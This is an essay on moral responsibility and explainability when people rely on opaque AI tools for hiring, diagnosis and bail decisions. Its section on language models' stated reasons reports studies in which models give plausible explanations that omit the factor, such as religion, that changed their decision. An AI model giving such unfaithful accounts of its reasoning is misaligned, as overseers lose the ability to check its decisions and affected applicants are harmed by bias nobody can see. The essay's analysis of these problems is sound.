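Susan cannot see how her ranking tool weights a broken work history because the developer keeps the weights secret. An engineer could look them up in a minute, and her company could have made disclosure a condition of buying the software. If the developer published the weights in a manual she couldn't follow, she would lack skill rather than information, a problem Jenna Burrell called "technical illiteracy" in 2016. Training or a colleague who could read the manual would help.

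Complexity is harder to remedy. A large neural network turns an application into a score using millions of adjustable numbers, few of which correspond to anything a recruiter would recognise, such as experience or reliability. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) explains that experts can also fail to understand such systems. An expert may know how a network works in general but have no time to trace all its connections, especially if the developer retrains it every few weeks. In other cases, nobody can say what the network's inner layers represent, however long they study them.

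If the developer keeps the tool's weights secret, the operator may have an excuse for not knowing them, but the developer does not. If the operator lacks the skill to understand the tool, she could have asked for help. If even experts cannot understand the tool, nobody she might ask can explain its reasoning.

### Herbert and the accredited tool

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, focus on complexity. They return to Herbert, the human resources manager who turned April down, and give him a decision tool accredited by a trustworthy organisation. The tool is biased against Black women and therefore recommends rejecting April. It gives no explanation, and Herbert has good reason to believe it has no such bias, so he follows the recommendation.

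An accredited tool could easily have a bias like this. *That wasn't me!*, a Lamarr Institute blog post by Baum's co-author Eva Schmidt, describes developers who test for discrimination and find none because the bias appears only for a rare combination of race and gender. Suppose the accreditor tries the tool on 1,000 past applications, 20 of them from Black women. If the tool misjudges 10 of those 20 and 30 of the other 980, it is right 96% of the time even though it misjudges half the applications from Black women.

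Baum and colleagues argue that Herbert is not accountable for the discrimination because he fails the knowledge condition. He knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. He may be responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against her, although both descriptions fit the same act.

Kozlovski argues that Herbert is not responsible in the other two senses either. Herbert cannot answer for the discrimination, because he can explain why he followed the tool but not why it ranked April so low, which makes him little more than a messenger. The discrimination is also not attributable to him, since it reflected no commitment of his, and it would be unfair to call him a racist because of it. Herbert could be responsible in all three senses when he ranked the candidates himself, but he is not responsible in any of them when he follows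 the tool.

These conclusions cover only the discrimination, not Herbert's decision to follow the tool.

The developer and the company may have been careful too, and the tool might be the least biased one anybody could build. Baum and colleagues think April should still be able to blame someone. They contrast her with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster, who has nobody to resent. The contrast shows that April is owed something Berta isn't, but an apology and a fresh hearing from the company might be enough. Baum and colleagues also argue that a person who expects blame will take more care, which is a better reason to want a human decision-maker who knows enough to deserve blame.

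### Why Herbert needs the tool's reasons

If an explanation revealed that the tool had marked April down for being a Black woman, Herbert would know that following its recommendation meant discriminating. But a tool may rely on details that stand in for race, such as her university, hobbies and postcode. Baum and colleagues expect Herbert to find these details suspicious, because they seem irrelevant to the job or because he recognises her university as a historically Black college. He could then check how the tool rates similar candidates.

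*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, 2023) tested whether explanations help people notice a model's bias. They helped participants detect direct bias but not bias through stand-ins, and in both cases they made participants more likely to agree with the biased model. When the bias was indirect, it helped to tell participants about the bias or about the link between the stand-in and the protected group. Someone would therefore probably have to discover that the postcodes were a problem and tell Herbert.

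The recruiter might also look for the wrong bias. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that 29 language models tended to favour female and Black candidates and to penalise disabled ones. A recruiter watching for discrimination against April could miss that the tool was penalising a disabled applicant.

Baum and colleagues' second argument concerns disagreement with the tool. Suppose Herbert reads the top ten applications himself and puts April in his top three for her experience, her grades from Yale, a foreign language and a period working abroad. The tool leaves her out of its top three. Herbert cannot tell whether it has a bug or a bias, or has detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. They say that whatever he decides will therefore be arbitrary. He would have the same problem if he were trying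 to harm the company by hiring someone unsuitable.

They conclude that an unexplained tool is either pointless, because the operator follows it only when he already agrees, or a threat to his responsibility, because it changes his mind for reasons he doesn't know. The first half seems too strong, because agreement from an independent source is a reason for more confidence, and unexplained disagreement is a reason to reread the file. The second half assumes Herbert has no other reason to trust the tool. If it had been right in 70 of their last 100 disagreements, following it would not be arbitrary.

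Herbert would still learn more from an explanation than from a track record, because he could find out what the disagreement was about. Baum and colleagues call it a "disagreement of fact" if Herbert believes that April has more relevant experience than the others and the tool's data indicate that she has less. He can settle that by checking her CV. In a "disagreement of relation", the person and the tool start from the same facts but differ in what those facts count for, or how much. Susan would have this kind of disagreement with her tool if she thought skill should have a weight of 0.5, and rereading the applications would not help her settle it.

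In another version of the story, April got into Yale only after her mother bribed the university. The tool and Herbert, here a man of low moral character, therefore both ignore Yale. The tool counts the bribe against April as evidence of poor integrity, but Herbert counts it in her favour because it shows that her family is rich and well connected. Baum and colleagues want an explanation to list the most relevant facts and show whether each counts for April, counts against her or cancels another fact, and how strongly.

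Herbert might read such an explanation and hire April for her family's connections. He would then know what he was doing, and others could fairly blame him for it. These explanations make it easier to hold someone responsible, but they don't guarantee a better decision.

### Blame for relying on the tool

Herbert would be to blame if his ignorance was his own fault, just as John would have had no excuse for starting the treadmill if he had ignored a warning sign. Baum and colleagues call this indirect responsibility. They say it doesn't apply to Herbert because he had good reason to trust the accreditation, so their conclusion depends heavily on how they set up the case. If the accreditor had tested the tool only on applicants for warehouse jobs and Herbert had never asked about the testing, his ignorance would be culpable, even if he could not have foreseen that the tool would wrong April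 in particular.

Relying on an opaque tool can be reasonable, though. Every hiring method, including Herbert's own judgement, will eventually be unfair to somebody. Whether he was reasonable to rely on the tool depends on what he knew about it and what he did to limit the harm.

A good track record is the most obvious reason to rely on a tool, but it can be hard to establish. Baum and colleagues point out that it is difficult to tell whether anyone found the best applicant. A company can see how the people it hired performed but rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done. The record should also cover cases similar to the one being decided, since a tool that is right 96% of the time may still misjudge half the applicants like April.

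The stakes affect how much evidence is enough. Baum and colleagues accept responsibility gaps for film recommendations, where a mistake wastes someone's evening. Reliance is also more reasonable when people can contest decisions. If April could ask a recruiter who had not seen the ranking for a second opinion, she might lose a fortnight to the tool's mistake instead of a job, and enough complaints like hers would expose the bias.

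Wood and Rebera put the burden of proof on the user, who should not use an opaque system unless it clearly improves results or saves work. Someone with no idea what mistakes the system might make, or how serious they would be, should not use it at all, and someone with a rough idea should restrict it to narrow tasks.

*Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (2021) notes that experts in a negligence case normally assess whether the clinician's reasoning was medically reasonable. It is unclear, the paper adds, how they could do this if the clinician relied on a model that nobody can interpret. They could at least assess her decision to rely on it, by asking what she knew about its results for patients like hers.

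If Herbert's reliance was reasonable, he doesn't deserve blame for the discrimination, but he should still tell April truthfully how he made the decision, reopen her application if he can and report the problem. Once April has complained, he has a reason to doubt the tool. If he then rejects another Black woman on its advice without checking, he can no longer say that he had no way of knowing.

### Human specialists and blood tests

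A family doctor who follows a cardiologist's recommendation may understand the reasoning behind it no better than Herbert understands his tool's. But she can ask the cardiologist to explain the recommendation, and mention facts about the patient that might change it. If the advice was negligent, the patient can complain about the cardiologist. Herbert's tool cannot be held accountable for its advice, so when he relies on it reasonably, April may have nobody else to hold accountable.

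Doctors cannot hold a laboratory test accountable for its results either, and few could explain its chemistry in detail. They can use it sensibly because they know how often it is wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a blood test detects 18 of them but gives a false alarm for 49 of the other 980. A patient who tests positive then has an 18 in 67 chance of having the disease, or about 27%. The doctor can combine that figure with the patient's symptoms and wishes.

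This works because the test measures one thing, which doctors can later confirm by other means, and leaves the decision to them. A mole classifier that displays a probability of cancer is fairly similar, except that it depends on its labellers' judgements about borderline moles. A tool that ranks job candidates is much less similar, because nobody can later examine the candidates and confirm which was best, and the ranking already includes somebody's view of what matters. Relying on an opaque tool is therefore easier to justify for a checkable fact than for a recommendation.

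### Feature scores, counterfactuals and simple models

Most explanation methods estimate how much each detail of a case, or "feature", affected the output, which is a more modest aim than listing reasons. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs them through the tool and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. SHAP estimates what each feature contributes in combination with the others, replacing missing features with values from a background set of cases. Its scores add up to the difference between the tool's output for this case and the tool's average output.

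SHAP is easy to apply by hand to Susan's tool, which weights skill at 0.7 and continuity at 0.3. If the background applicants average 6 for skill and 7 for continuity, their average total is 6.3.

| Candidate A | Score | Average | Weight | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 9 | 6 | 0.7 | +2.1 |
| Continuity | 4 | 7 | 0.3 | −0.9 |

Adding the SHAP scores to 6.3 gives A's total of 7.5. If Susan saw only the last column, she would learn that A's skill helped more than her career break hurt, but not what the weights were, because a score of −0.9 could also come from a weight of 0.9 and a continuity score one point below average. And if the background applicants had averaged 4 for continuity, the career break would have a SHAP score of 0, even though neither A nor the tool had changed.

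Different methods can also explain the same tool differently. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a 2026 study of credit risk, compared LIME and SHAP on 100 cases and found that they shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them quite differently. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, came eleventh under SHAP. A loan officer who wanted to give an applicant the main reason for a refusal would have to choose between the two methods. SHAP's top five features accounted for only about two thirds of the total SHAP scores, so a short list would also have left out a good deal.

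*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that LIME can give different explanations for the same patient, because the result depends on which altered copies of the patient's data it happens to generate. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a dishonest developer can conceal a model's bias by making its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

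Feature scores may also change who seems responsible. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people judged whether cars were worth more than $15,000. The researchers gave everyone advice from an AI system set up to be wrong half the time, and showed about half the participants SHAP feature scores as well. The scores made the system seem more transparent. Participants who found it more transparent trusted its competence more and attributed more responsibility to it, and both attitudes were associated with abandoning a right answer for a wrong one. Apart from its links to these attitudes, perceived transparency was associated with fewer such mistakes, but overall it was associated with more.

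The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, so the links between attitudes and mistakes are correlations, and mistakes about car prices had little consequence for the participants. The result still raises a problem for Baum and colleagues, who want explanations so that Herbert can take responsibility. An explanation might instead make him feel that the tool is responsible.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result. Susan could truthfully tell candidate B that he would have beaten A with a skill score of 7.3 instead of 7, or with a continuity score of 8.7 instead of 8. This is useful to an applicant who wants to try again, but many counterfactuals are true, and somebody has to choose which to present. Baum and colleagues add that counterfactuals may not show how a fact affected the result. If Herbert learns that the tool would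 have recommended April if there had been no bribe, he can't tell whether it counted the bribe against her or merely stopped counting Yale in her favour.

An inherently interpretable model avoids these problems because the operator can follow the actual calculation. Susan's tool would be interpretable in this way if the developer showed her the weights. She could then work out that A wins only if skill has a weight above two thirds, and decide whether she agrees with that weighting. Kozlovski notes that interpretable models take a lot of computing resources and expertise to design, and for some tasks, such as reading photographs of moles, it is hard to see what a short list of weights would refer to. But if a tool only combines a few scores from a CV, its developer should have to explain why a simple formula would not do.

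### A language model's stated reasons

A language model can explain its recommendation in ordinary sentences, but the explanation may not describe what led to the recommendation. If Herbert asked one why it ranked April low, he could get a sensible paragraph about her experience. That paragraph would look like what Baum and colleagues were asking for, but the model generates it as it generates any other text, and it may not reflect how the model reached the ranking. Kozlovski quotes Barez and colleagues, who wrote in a 2025 paper that this gap between stated reasoning and actual process "is not a rare anomaly".

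Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models from 2025 on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They made pairs of applications that differed in one respect and looked for differences that changed the model's decision but that the model rarely cited. In one pair, one sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan. Neither response cited religion. One described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the other said that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

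In the hiring task, several models favoured women and applicants with Black-sounding names by about three to five points without citing gender or race. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, whether or not it is unfair. In many other cases the models did cite the detail that changed the decision.

Only the comparison revealed the influence of religion. A loan officer who read one of these responses would have found nothing wrong with it, because a high debt-to-income ratio is a good reason to refuse a loan.

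Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models cases about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and had other models predict the answers to slightly different cases, with and without the explanations. Their measure is

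gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain would be 0.06/0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. By this measure, the actual gains were between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that isn't available from outside.

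However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The two studies are compatible because an explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit a detail that changes a few decisions in a hundred. April's might be one of them. Someone responsible for many decisions could reasonably use a model's explanations to learn its general tendencies, but those explanations are weak evidence that a particular rejection was fair.

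Testing the model is more informative than reading its explanation of itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests models by having them describe a change that would alter their answer, and counts the description as faithful only if the change does alter it. Herbert could run the same test on April's application, though he would learn only about the changes he tried.

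The wording of an explanation can also be biased. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) found that language models described the female versions of matched résumés with warmer adjectives and the male versions with more words suggesting drive. A recruiter might pick up that stereotype from the explanations even if the recommendations were the same.

### Reasons that do not settle a choice

Kozlovski raises a problem that would remain even if a tool's explanation were perfectly faithful. He imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana instead of a pear and gives the banana's creaminess as its reason. When the user asks whether creaminess is better than the pear's sweetness, the system answers that it isn't. It doesn't rank soft fruit above crunchy fruit either. Its answers include sweetness as a good reason to choose the pear, and creaminess only as a reason to choose the banana. Everything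 in the explanation may be true, but it doesn't justify choosing the banana *over the pear*.

The planner could not have fixed this by giving more reasons, because there may be no more to give. Reasons often make several options acceptable without making any of them best. Kozlovski borrows an example from Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and for most people it wouldn't.

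If a tool recommends giving an organ to patient A because she is younger, the doctor knows one consideration in A's favour. But patient B may have young children or be in better general health. Kozlovski argues that to answer for the choice, the doctor needs to know how the tool weighed such considerations against each other.

He thinks a list of reasons may be enough for accountability, where the main concern is whether anyone acted on a bad reason. Such a list is less useful for answerability and attributability. A doctor who can't say why patient A came before patient B cannot fully justify the decision to B's family. And when the reasons leave a choice open, the person who chooses has the most room to express her own values. Ruth Chang argues that in such cases people can commit themselves to one option and so make it the right one for them. If a tool has already chosen, the doctor may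 see good reasons for its choice and never ask which patient she would have chosen.

Kozlovski also doubts Baum and colleagues' proposal to state how strongly each reason counts. There may be no correct way to weigh a patient's being young against a patient's having young children, so a precise figure would falsely suggest that there is one. This is a good objection to treating the figure as the correct weighting. But if the tool used a figure to choose, the doctor needs to see it, precisely because no fact about the patients required it.

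Some philosophers think tools should make no recommendation in such cases. Kozlovski replies that this could make the tools much less useful if the cases are common. A hospital could instead decide openly how to choose between patients with equally strong claims, for example by waiting time or by lottery. The doctor could then tell B's family that both patients had a good claim and that the hospital applied its rule. That would justify the decision without falsely claiming that A deserved the organ more.

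### Explanation and practised judgement

Filippo Santoni de Sio, who helped develop the idea of meaningful human control, thinks explainability is useful but "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for dealing with responsibility gaps (quoted in Kozlovski). An explanation is not sufficient because Herbert could have an excellent one but lack the time to read it or the authority to act on it. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than people who had a meaningful choice.

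Whether a tool must be explainable depends on the kind of responsibility involved. A doctor can be accountable for how she uses a blood test she can't explain, and a company can be accountable for a tool it should have tested. Answerability is more demanding, because April cannot learn from the tool's track record what counted against her.

Wood and Rebera propose that people who use opaque systems should rely more on practised judgement. They draw on Aristotle's idea that a person of good character and long experience can see what a situation requires without applying a rule. An officer might notice that a target is lawful but that something about the situation gives her reason not to attack. She can also learn to judge the system itself, much as a skilled handler learns to sense when an animal is near its limits. They see this judgement as a complement to explanations and rules.

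They also treat judgement as a limited resource. A commander should hand tasks to an opaque system only if she would otherwise become too tired or overloaded to make the remaining decisions well. If she still has plenty of judgement left at the end of the day, she delegated too much. This rule would prevent people from using opaque tools out of habit, but it seems risky to aim for exhaustion when the last decision of the day may be the hardest. An exhausted commander is also less able to supervise the tasks she has delegated.

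The comparison with an animal handler works best when the user soon finds out about mistakes. A handler sees when a dog follows the wrong scent. Herbert rarely learns that a rejected applicant would have excelled, so he could use the tool for ten years and become more confident without becoming a better judge of it. The developer might also retrain the tool every few weeks, and Herbert's experience with the old version might not apply to the new one.

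Even where practised judgement is reliable, it may not make a decision easier to justify. Wood and Rebera describe it as something nobody can fully turn into rules or put into words. An officer who overrules a targeting system because the situation feels wrong has made the decision her own, and she may well be right. But if an inquiry later asks, she may be no more able than Herbert to explain why she overruled the system that day and followed it the day before.

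## What human reviewers do with a tool's advice

Hospitals and courts often treat a person's power to overrule a tool as proof that she is in control. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, she has the relevant kind of control only if good reasons against a recommendation could lead her to reject it. Researchers can test this by giving people bad advice and counting how often they follow it, or by examining what judges did with advice in real cases.

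### Doctors and a failing classifier

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. Eighteen were students, and only 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers told everyone that the system had scored 96% in validation. In the experiment, it classified 90% of the first ten recordings correctly, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the image of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, a further sign that something was wrong.

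The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where all ten of the system's answers were wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, every mistake in that block matched the system's answer. Participants therefore agreed with a wrong answer 42% of the time, though they would have made some of those mistakes unaided. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

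Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the system's answer, and could then revise their own. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to stop people from adopting advice without thinking, but it did not help. In the last block, these participants got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The accuracy of their initial answers stayed about the same throughout the experiment, but their confidence in those answers fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had heard about the 96% doubted themselves when they should have doubted the system.

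Psychologists use "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice about mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. But people also reject good advice. In the first block of the heart study, participants did worse than the system would have done alone, so they must have overruled some correct answers. *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine* (Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues) describes a general tendency to give other people's advice too little weight, and mixed evidence on whether people trust algorithms more or less than human advisers. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) reports a fairly consistent finding that a person with a decision aid does no better than the better of the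 two alone. Most people's problem seems to be knowing when to trust the tool, rather than trusting it too much or too little overall.

The participants could reject any answer, so in one sense they had full control. But we can blame a doctor for accepting a wrong answer only if we think she should have noticed the problem. The mismatched images were a little like the warning sign above John's treadmill button. If most trained people overlook a sign, it is hard to call any one of them negligent, and more reasonable to criticise a hospital that relied on them to see it.

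The experiment was artificial in ways that could have affected its results. The system got worse quickly and always in the same order, and the participants had no patient in front of them and no other test results. A real fault might be harder to notice, but a doctor with a breathless patient would have more reason to question a "normal" result.

### Judges who follow a recommendation

Unlike laboratory experiments, court records cover decisions with real consequences, but researchers have to infer what caused a change. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses a reform in Kentucky to separate the effects of a tool's recommendations from those of its predictions. Kentucky's bail judges already received a prediction of whether each defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants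 at low or moderate risk, without changing how it calculated risk.

If judges used the tool only to predict what defendants would do, the recommendation should have made no difference, because it contained no new information about any defendant. But decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk ones. Part of the increase may have come from the reform's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously done in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% rise in cases near the cut-off to the recommendation itself. Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors at all. Judges had little need of a tool to see that these defendants were low-risk, but still became about 15 percentage points more likely to be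 lenient towards them.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges, because a judge who followed it could share the blame with the legislature that issued it if a released defendant committed a crime. The figures fit this account, but they don't measure anyone's fear of blame. The judges may also have accepted that the legislature was entitled to decide how much risk justifies money bail. Judges who followed the recommendation for that reason would have endorsed its values as part of their role, unlike judges who followed it to share the blame, but their decisions would look the same in the records.

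Evidence from Virginia makes it more plausible that judges use a tool's advice as cover. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a tool that the state introduced to allow longer sentences for sex offenders with high scores. The tool never recommended a shorter sentence, yet average sentences for rape fell by about 24% after its introduction. Several judges told the researchers that a low score served as a second opinion they could cite if someone they had treated leniently reoffended. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and also found strategic use of risk scores.

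A judge who uses a score as cover may still be fully exercising her own judgement. She may have wanted to be lenient all along but lacked the nerve. The decision would then express her values, but she would have used the score to make other people less likely to hold her to account for it.

### Judges who overrule the tool

Kentucky's judges still rejected the recommendation in many cases. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, full compliance would have raised the pretrial release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only 4, from 63% to 67%. Some judges ignore tools altogether, and a tool that nobody consults can't create an attributability gap, whatever its values. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), which draws on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, reports that judges there overwhelmingly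 disregarded a new sentencing tool and called it "useless" and "a waste of time".

When Virginia judges overruled the state's other tool, which was for nonviolent offenders, they brought back leniency toward young defendants. The tool recommended alternatives to jail or prison for anyone with a low enough score. It gave young people high scores because they reoffend more often. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, since teenagers and young adults are more impulsive and many grow out of crime. Among defendants with the same score and the same sentence under the guidelines, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to keep those under 23 out of jail or prison.

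Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice. Young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it actually rose by 4. The tool's designers had treated youth only as a sign of danger, while judges still gave it much of its earlier weight as a reason for leniency.

Judges' freedom to depart from the tool also allowed racial disparity. Among defendants whose scores were too high for a recommendation of leniency, judges spared Black defendants about 3 percentage points less often than white defendants with similar scores and guideline sentences. Both this disparity and the judges' mercy towards the young made the sentences more attributable to the judges, but only the mercy is easy to defend. In the version of their study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac add that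 strict compliance with the tool would have reduced incarceration overall, so the judges' departures, taken together, sent more people to jail despite that mercy.

In Kentucky, a racial gap emerged that may not reflect any judge's values. An earlier, 2024 version of the bail study reports that the recommendation increased leniency by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the reform, the two groups had been treated similarly at the same level of risk. Albright found that most of the difference arose between judges rather than within their courtrooms. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, and the gap shrank by about three quarters once the analysis let each judge respond differently. A judge could therefore have treated every defendant in her county alike and still contributed to a statewide disparity. Someone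 who complained about the disparity would have trouble finding a person to attribute it to.

Overruling a tool also does not show that a judge knows something the tool's designers missed. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where the law allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear or commit a new crime. A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one because she releases fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants in 100, for example, they asked how many would have misbehaved if the algorithm had picked the 80. Nobody can observe what detained people would have done, so the researchers estimated it from the differences between strict and lenient judges, to whom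 the court had assigned cases more or less at random.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The two groups overruled it at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

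The comparison holds the release rate fixed, so it mostly excludes disagreements about how cautious to be. The remaining disagreement is closer to one of fact, and most of these judges were wrong. The results apply much less to sentencing, where a judge may properly care about guilt and mercy as well as risk. Even at a bail hearing, a judge who overrules the algorithm for a bad reason has made her own decision, so she is easier to blame than one who followed it, but the defendant was probably worse off because she overruled it.

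### Tools that change what people think

The judges who spared the young brought their own values to the decision, but a tool can also shape its users' values, as the ranking might shape Susan's. Researchers have tested this most directly with writing assistants, which suggest how to continue a sentence.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one side. Another 500 people then rated the opinions in the posts. The assistant affected both what participants wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey.

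*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments, with 2,582 people, that found the same kind of shift on several public issues. Participants who only read the assistant's suggestions as ordinary text shifted less than those who received them while writing, so the arguments alone can't account for the whole effect. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce it. Most participants considered the biased assistant reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

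*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a process that may help explain these results. People who write with AI spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the ones it suggests. They still reject some suggestions, but the suggestions determine which ideas they consider.

These findings make sincere approval weaker evidence of endorsement. If software suggested the wording of Susan's rejections, she might adopt the view of career breaks implied by its suggestions and honestly deny that they had influenced her. Warning her that the suggestions were biased might not prevent this, even though a warning seems to provide the kind of insight that endorsement requires.

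But an influenced opinion can still be the person's own, and a participant who moved towards the assistant's position may have been persuaded by a good argument. The surveys came soon after the writing, so they can't show whether the new opinions would last a week or hold up against a serious objection. The participants also weren't making decisions about anybody. A recruiter who only reads a ranking is closer to the people who read static text, and the effect on them was smaller.

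Asking recruiters to record their weights before they see a ranking would reveal such a shift but might not prevent it. In the heart study, doctors who had committed to an answer still switched to a worse one.

### Who feels responsible, and whom others blame

A person's sense of responsibility is another possible safeguard, because someone who expects to answer for a decision may check it more carefully. *Don't blame me*, the drone study mentioned earlier, tested how much choice people need to feel responsible. Its 274 participants watched a delivery drone get into trouble ten times and had seven seconds each time to pick a response. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI system greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the last round, every action led to a crash, and the participants then rated their own responsibility.

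People with one available action felt much less responsible than people with two, four or six, and there was no significant difference among those three groups. This suggests that designers can remove most of the bad options without making people feel much less responsible, but accuracy improved only in the group with one option.

The result is more troubling because no available action in the last round could have saved the drone, so a participant with six options had no more power to prevent that crash than a participant with one. Participants still felt more responsible when they had more options. A company could probably keep its reviewers feeling responsible by giving them a useless second option, and the researchers warn against such "pseudo-choices". Since the participants were volunteers with a simulated drone, the study can't show how a professional would feel after a real crash,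 and no measure of feelings can settle whether she would deserve blame.

People can also use a machine to avoid feeling responsible for doing something they want to do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues had participants report die rolls for money, so that they could earn more by lying. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. When participants instead had a machine report the rolls and could set it a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, more than four in five cheated. They cheated much less when they had to write the machine an explicit rule, which would have meant spelling out the lie.

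These machines acted for people instead of advising them, and the sums were small. But the experiment shows that values can enter a tool differently from the way they did in Susan's case. Susan does not know what the software rewards, whereas someone who turns a dial towards "profit" has a fair idea of what will follow and prefers not to say it. An executive who asked a supplier for software that would "reduce claims costs", and never asked how, might be in the same position. Her ignorance of the details would be a poor excuse, because she chose not to find out.

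Observers seem to judge a professional partly by whether she agreed with the machine. In an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, American adults acted as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, and about 73% did when the radiologist had overruled an AI system that detected the bleed. When the system had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, which was not reliably different from the result without AI.

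So a doctor who wrongly overrules a tool can expect more blame, while one who follows its mistaken advice may get little protection. This partly supports Albright's account of the Kentucky judges. The added risk of blame also gives professionals a reason to follow a recommendation whether or not it is right. Real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as predictions.

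### Whether requiring oversight makes matters worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that required officials to supervise algorithms in some way. Drawing on earlier evidence of this kind, he argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require. More importantly, he argued that the policies do harm because they legitimise flawed tools. A government that would never let software of doubtful accuracy decide who goes to jail can adopt the same software once a judge has the final say. If the judge can't reliably catch the software's mistakes, the public has accepted it in return for a protection that doesn't work. The requirement also shifts attention from the officials who chose the tool to the person who makes the final decision, who may take the blame.

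Green wanted an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan. Usually, the presence of a human reviewer serves as the justification. Green did not conclude that agencies should remove the reviewers.

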